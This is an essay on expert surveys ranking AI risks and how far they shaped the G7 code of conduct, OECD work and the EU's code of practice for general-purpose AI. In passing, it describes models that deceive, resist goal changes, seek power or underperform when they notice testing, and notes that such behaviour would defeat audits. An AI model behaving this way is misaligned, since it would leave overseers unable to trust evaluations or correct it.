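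Even a correct ranking of risks by expected harm wouldn't tell officials how to divide a budget, because it leaves out what each remedy costs and achieves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this about their own study, writing that a catastrophic risk nobody can reduce may call for restrictions on deployment, while a moderate one may be very easy to fix.

### How to publish disagreement

Publishing the full distribution of answers would let readers apply whichever rule they prefer. MIT's interactive page for the Delphi results lets readers switch between the chance of catastrophe, the mean severity and a full distribution across the five levels of harm. But that distribution is an average of all the experts' distributions, so it shows how unsure the panel was as a whole, not how much its members disagreed. The chart for misalignment would look the same whether every expert gave catastrophe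 a 17% chance or a sixth of them gave it almost 100% and the rest almost 0%.

A histogram of individual answers would make the difference visible. For the invented panel of ten, it would show eight experts at 1%, two at 50% and nobody near the mean of 10.8%. The Delphi panel received histograms as feedback between rounds, so the researchers already had a suitable format.

Variance is more compact, but different patterns of disagreement can have the same variance. In the invented example, misalignment has a mean of 10.8% and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 19.6 percentage points. One expert at 70% and nine at a little over 4% would give almost exactly the same mean and standard deviation. Only one person would then disagree with the rest, and the organisers could ask that person why. Adding the median and the range of the middle 80% of answers would help readers tell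 such cases apart.

Unlike these figures, a policy Delphi can show why experts disagree, because its organisers deliberately recruit people with opposing views and ask for their reasons. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people from European institutions, universities, think tanks and industry to take part in one. In the first round, the experts rated how likely and how desirable each statement about future policy was, and they could comment on every question.

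Asking experts to rate desirability and likelihood separately produced the study's clearest finding, which was that they considered policies such as greater citizen participation desirable but unlikely to happen. A single importance score would have made this look like lukewarm support. The researchers also graded agreement on each statement as high if more than 80% of answers were at the same end of the five-point scale, medium if more than 70% were, and low if more than 60% were.

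A policy Delphi on misalignment could ask experts which step in the argument for a catastrophe they reject. Two experts who both put the probability of catastrophe at 1% may reject different steps, and an official who knew only the average estimate couldn't tell which evidence to look for.

A panel that organisers chose for its variety can't show how common each opinion is in the field. If they recruit ten optimists and ten pessimists, an even split doesn't show that the field is evenly divided. The organisers can also miss a viewpoint. The European study, for example, received only two answers from industry in the first round and one in the second. Its researchers could quote only a few of the experts' many comments, so readers depend on the researchers' selection.

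### The case for a single list

The best argument for a single ranked list is that officials can use it. A ministry with money for only three projects can choose them more easily from a ranked list than from a page of histograms. Saeri and colleagues asked for up to three top concerns partly because this resembles the choice that decision-makers face. They also cite NIST, which tells organisations in its risk management framework to set priorities for the same reason.

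A list can direct attention even if its order is imprecise. Peter Slattery, one of the Delphi study's researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the results are "the things that experts think are worth paying attention to now". For that purpose, it hardly matters whether weapons and cyberattacks come first or third. Publishing every possible order also lets a lobbyist or minister pick whichever one supports a decision they have already made.

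Readers rarely treat a list as a rough guide. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the five risks with the highest mean severity scores in the Delphi study as the five most likely causes of catastrophe. False information is on that list at 12.8%, but Saeri and colleagues put misalignment at about 17% and governance failure at 14%, and PPC Land gives 17% for environmental harm. False information is therefore eighth at best, and Axios left out misalignment, which belongs in the top six.

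A list would mislead less if it grouped risks that the data can't separate, named the rule used to combine the answers and noted which risks would move a long way under another rule. In the invented example, it would note that misalignment comes first by the mean and second by the median, because two experts in ten consider it extremely dangerous. The organisers could commit to a main rule before they see the answers, so that nobody can pick the most convenient order. That rule should depend on the list's purpose. An agency that prepares for disasters has good reason to use the mean chance of catastrophe, since it must not overlook a minority that may be right, while a body that wants to report what a typical expert thinks should use the median.

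## From rankings to policy on alignment

A ranking could have changed a policy only if it came first, and the case is stronger if policymakers cited it. The ranking should also explain the policy better than other possible causes, such as a summit, a promise by AI companies or new evidence. By these criteria, the surveys had little influence on how the G7 and the EU dealt with the risk of losing control of AI. Both seem to have taken most of their wording from company promises and a summit declaration.

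### The G7's code of conduct

The G7 ministers endorsed the questionnaire report on 7 September 2023. On 30 October, the G7 leaders welcomed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a set of 11 voluntary actions. The first action is to identify and reduce risks, and it lists seven that developers should test for, including the risk of models "making copies of themselves", or self-replicating.

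The ministers' summary of the questionnaire had not mentioned self-replication. But several AI companies had promised in July to test for it, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The table compares the code's seven risks with the companies' list and the ministers' summary.

| Risk in the G7 code, October 2023 | On the companies' list of risks to test for, July 2023? | In the ministers' summary of the questionnaire, September 2023? |
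|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes, except nuclear | No |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Possibly, under "security and safety" |
| Health and safety, including AI control of physical systems | Physical systems only | Possibly, under "security and safety" |
| Self-replication, or training other models | Self-replication only | No |
| Bias and breaches of privacy law | Bias only | Yes |
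| Disinformation and threats to democratic values | No | Disinformation only |
| A chain reaction affecting a whole city or community | No | No |

The code and the companies' list give the first five risks in the same order, and some of the wording is identical. Both texts mention "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" and add that such abilities could be useful for defence. The White House had also announced that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. The US government therefore probably brought the companies' list to the G7 negotiations. This fits with *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, in which Habuka and Socol de la Osa write that the code aligns closely with policies G7 members already had.

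The drafting had also begun before the questionnaire results came out. The G7 ministers' September statement, which presented the results, already contained ten possible principles for developers, including counterparts to each of the companies' eight commitments. But officials had probably seen the results over the summer, so they could still have affected the principles.

The questionnaire explains other parts of the code better. Disinformation, which every G7 member had named, is on the code's list but not on the companies'. The code's last action covers personal data and intellectual property, which had no principle of their own in September. Most G7 members had named copyright and privacy, whereas the companies had promised nothing about copyright. But the leaders had put disinformation and intellectual property on the agenda in May, before anyone answered the questionnaire, so the agenda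 explains these additions about as well as the questionnaire does.

The survey has only an indirect role in the documents. The code builds on the OECD's AI principles and doesn't mention the survey. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders say they are building on the ministers' September statement, which had endorsed the survey report.

The G7's code doesn't mention extinction, misalignment or loss of control, and the G7 asks developers to pay attention to the seven risks only "as appropriate". Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* therefore read too much into the code by interpreting it as tacit support for the controversial idea that AI may threaten humanity as much as nuclear war does.

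The OECD then designed a form for developers to report how they follow the code. It opened a consultation on 22 July 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on the application of Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* (2024), and launched the finished version in 2025. The pilot version, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), reprints the seven risks and asks how an organisation identifies, classifies and tests for them. It has no separate question for each risk, so a company could describe its tests for bioweapons in detail and leave out self-replication.

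### The OECD's next projects

The link between a list of priorities and later work is clearest at the OECD. On 14 November 2024, the day it published its ten risks, its expert group met to plan the following year. Schönstein, one of the co-chairs, said the group would now look closely at priorities that it and the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that had joined forces with the OECD, had identified. According to the OECD, members discussed three proposals:

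- An analysis of the benefits and risks of AI agents, with a system for classifying them
- A study of "red lines", or limits that AI must not cross, in high-risk industries
- A collection of tools and good practices for making AI safe by design

Work on safe design could help with misaligned objectives, one of the ten risks, but none of the proposals was specifically about misalignment. They also didn't include Rossi's June suggestion to explain the different sides of the debate over loss of control. The group may have wanted to avoid duplication. According to the OECD, members had warned in June against repeating the work of other bodies, including the new AI safety institutes. At the November meeting, Bengio presented a draft of the International AI Safety Report, which covers the same debate. In the end, members favoured writing scenarios of how AI's abilities might develop and affect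 particular sectors.

Outside events explain the choice of projects at least as well as the survey does. One expert considered red lines timely because parts of the EU's AI Act would take effect in February 2025. The OECD also ran a survey on thresholds, which are levels of risk, ability or computing power at which developers must act. The researchers who presented its first results noted that the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 had stressed thresholds and that the AI Act already used them. Members of the expert group proposed work on thresholds a month after the summit.

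### How the EU chose its four risks

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets extra duties for makers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. In a statement on *Safety & Security Chapter*, a Future of Life Institute web page, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these companies must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

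An appendix to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives the basis for this list. The drafters considered the types, nature and sources of systemic risks, as well as "international approaches" under recital 110, an explanatory passage at the start of the AI Act, but they cite no survey.

The European Commission's *Recital 110* shows what these international approaches were. It repeats the G7 code's seven risks in the same order, down to the chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". Before them comes a risk that isn't in the G7 code, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the same phrase from the declaration that governments signed at the Bletchley Park summit. The wording therefore suggests this sequence:

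1. In July 2023, AI companies promise the White House that they will test for self-replication.
2. On 30 October 2023, the G7 includes self-replication in its code of conduct.
3. At the start of November 2023, governments at Bletchley Park warn of "issues of control".
4. EU lawmakers combine the G7 list and the Bletchley phrase in recital 110.
5. In July 2025, the drafters of the EU code cite the recital and make loss of control one of the four risks.

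The UN poll and the OECD's list of ten risks both came out in 2024, early enough to influence the last step. But the UN's experts ranked loss of control well below discrimination, so drafters who followed that ranking would have had no reason to choose loss of control over discrimination.

New evidence may have influenced how the code's drafters described the risk. Recital 110 mentions only alignment and self-replication, whereas the code's definition of loss of control adds deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and power-seeking. The code's glossary also describes models that deliberately do badly when they notice they are being tested. Researchers had already observed some of this behaviour in experiments when the code was drafted. The experiments can't explain why EU lawmakers included control in the recital, because that wording dates from 2023.

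The recital doesn't explain the whole list either, since it also includes discrimination and privacy, which are not among the four. The drafters narrowed the list over several versions. The first had six systemic risks, according to Torchio and Goodger's *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025), and the second added a separate group of "additional risks for consideration". The third, published in March 2025, moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*.

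The drafters seem to have relied on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On this reading, discrimination doesn't qualify, because simple hiring software can also discriminate. Escaping human control probably does, because it would take abilities that simpler systems lack.

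Politicians who had negotiated the Act rejected this reading. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025) argued that the drafters had confused which models the extra duties cover with which risks must be assessed. In their view, a model's capabilities help to decide whether the duties apply, but once they do, its maker must assess every systemic risk the model poses, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, argued for a different list of risks by pointing out that the International AI Safety Report, a written assessment rather than a survey, treats privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks.

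Lobbying may have mattered too. Torchio and Goodger cite a campaign group's finding that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission, and they report that companies strongly opposed strict rules on risk. The industry had been promising tests for weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication since 2023, so some of these companies may have had less reason to resist those tests.

The critics won a partial concession. Under the final code, companies must also consider risks such as discrimination, loss of privacy and concentration of power when they decide which other systemic risks their models pose. Torchio and Goodger write that the final version no longer distinguishes between systemic risks, but the appendix still lists four that every company must assess. Benifei later said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice* that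 the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, but that AI companies had also obtained "important concessions".

### Do extreme risks crowd out present harms?

The argument over the EU's list is part of a wider dispute about which AI risks deserve attention. Some people fear that talk of catastrophe distracts governments from harm that AI is already doing. A researcher notes in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, from the Cambridge existential-risk centre CSER, that problems such as bias and loss of privacy affect many systems in use today, often at the expense of vulnerable communities. Others worry that lists based on consensus leave out unlikely but extreme dangers because few people rank them first.

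In the EU code, loss of control stayed compulsory while discrimination became optional. The drafters made discrimination optional because of how they read a legal definition, not because loss of control crowded it out. The compulsory list had no fixed length, so they could have included both. The AI Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, so the code isn't the EU's only protection against discrimination.

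Work on one risk is more likely to crowd out work on another when officials enforce the rules, because staff time is limited. Until a regulator has enough staff, checking a company's tests for loss of control leaves less time to check its tests for bias. The chairs who led the drafting wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

The best experimental evidence concerns the public rather than governments. The European think tank CERRE (2023) blamed sensationalist media for the divide between existential and immediate concerns. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such coverage changes what people worry about. Across three experiments, 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made readers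 more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms.

This is evidence against the idea that worry about one risk simply replaces worry about another. It is weaker evidence about policy, because money a ministry spends on one risk can't also be spent on the other, even if people worry about both.

Some evidence suggests that AI's benefits have crowded out both kinds of risk. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counted the promises about AI that G7 leaders made at their summits. Risks were the subject of 21 of the 24 promises in 2018 but only eight of the 47 in 2025, when most of the rest were about AI's benefits. Promises to promote gender equality fell from eight to one. Canada hosted both summits and Donald Trump was the US president both times, so a change of host or US president can't explain the shift. The leaders may have come to expect more economic growth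 from AI. Kirton's count gives a vague promise the same weight as an expensive programme, but it isn't evidence that fear of catastrophe pushed other harms off the agenda.

The EU code is also a counterexample to the claim that consensus neglects extreme risks. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the drafting, and its list of four risks still includes loss of control. But unlike the UN poll, the drafting process didn't count how many participants worried about each risk. The chairs decided what to do with the comments, so they could keep a risk that most participants would have ranked low.

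### Ranking measures instead of risks

Governments can also ask experts which measures would work, and experts who rank the risks differently may give the same answer. For example, an expert most worried about loss of control and another most worried about discrimination might both want independent auditors to test a model before its release.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 such measures, intended to inform the EU code. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would reduce risks in four areas: critical sectors, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and other threats to public health, and discrimination. The table shows the lowest and highest agreement across these areas for five of the measures.

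| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Risk limits that halt development or release | 51–78% |

Experts seem to agree much more here than in the surveys of risks, but the question was also easier. They could approve of all 27 measures without giving anything up. Uuk and colleagues also told them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Many disagreements about regulation are about these points.

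The experts had to be more selective when they chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Almost two thirds included independent audits, the most popular choice. If choices were spread evenly, 37% of the experts would have picked each measure, so audits got about 1.8 times an even share, compared with about 2.1 times for the Delphi panel's most common concern. By this comparison, the experts agreed no more about measures than about risks. However, it slightly understates agreement about measures, because even a unanimous choice could get only 2.7 times an even share.

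The panel may also have been unusually favourable to regulation. Only 25% of the 303 people invited took part. About 80% of respondents worked at universities or non-profit organisations and 8% in industry, compared with 17% of those invited. Companies would have to pay for most of the measures, so their staff might have been more likely to object.

Experts also agree less when they discuss the details. Many liked the idea of independent audits, but some pointed out that auditors have no standard tests and may not be independent enough. Respondents to the OECD's thresholds survey, which 166 experts answered, agreed that companies or governments shouldn't set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to check whether a developer has crossed one. They disagreed about what should happen next. Experts can agree that a threshold is needed without agreeing on how large a risk is or how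 much risk is acceptable. At the November meeting, some members of the expert group separated the first question, which researchers can study, from the second, which depends on people's values.

The final EU code matches much of what Uuk and colleagues' panel wanted. It includes risk assessments before release, incident reporting and external evaluations, although companies can skip the external evaluations for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. The main exception is whistleblower protection, which had the most consistent support across the four areas of any measure in the table. Torchio and Goodger say the drafters removed it from the final version.

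The survey came out eight months before the code, and Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote it, also became involved in the code, though the study describes the two roles as unrelated. But the match is weak evidence that the survey influenced the code, because the drafters could have found the same ideas elsewhere. The researchers had taken their 27 measures from earlier proposals, including the White House commitments, and some companies had already adopted several of them.

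Loss of control was not one of the four areas, even though 38% of the panel specialised in AI safety. Experts who supported a measure for those areas might not support it for loss of control. An audit can show whether a model gives biased answers, but it would be less reliable if the model recognised tests and hid what it can do.
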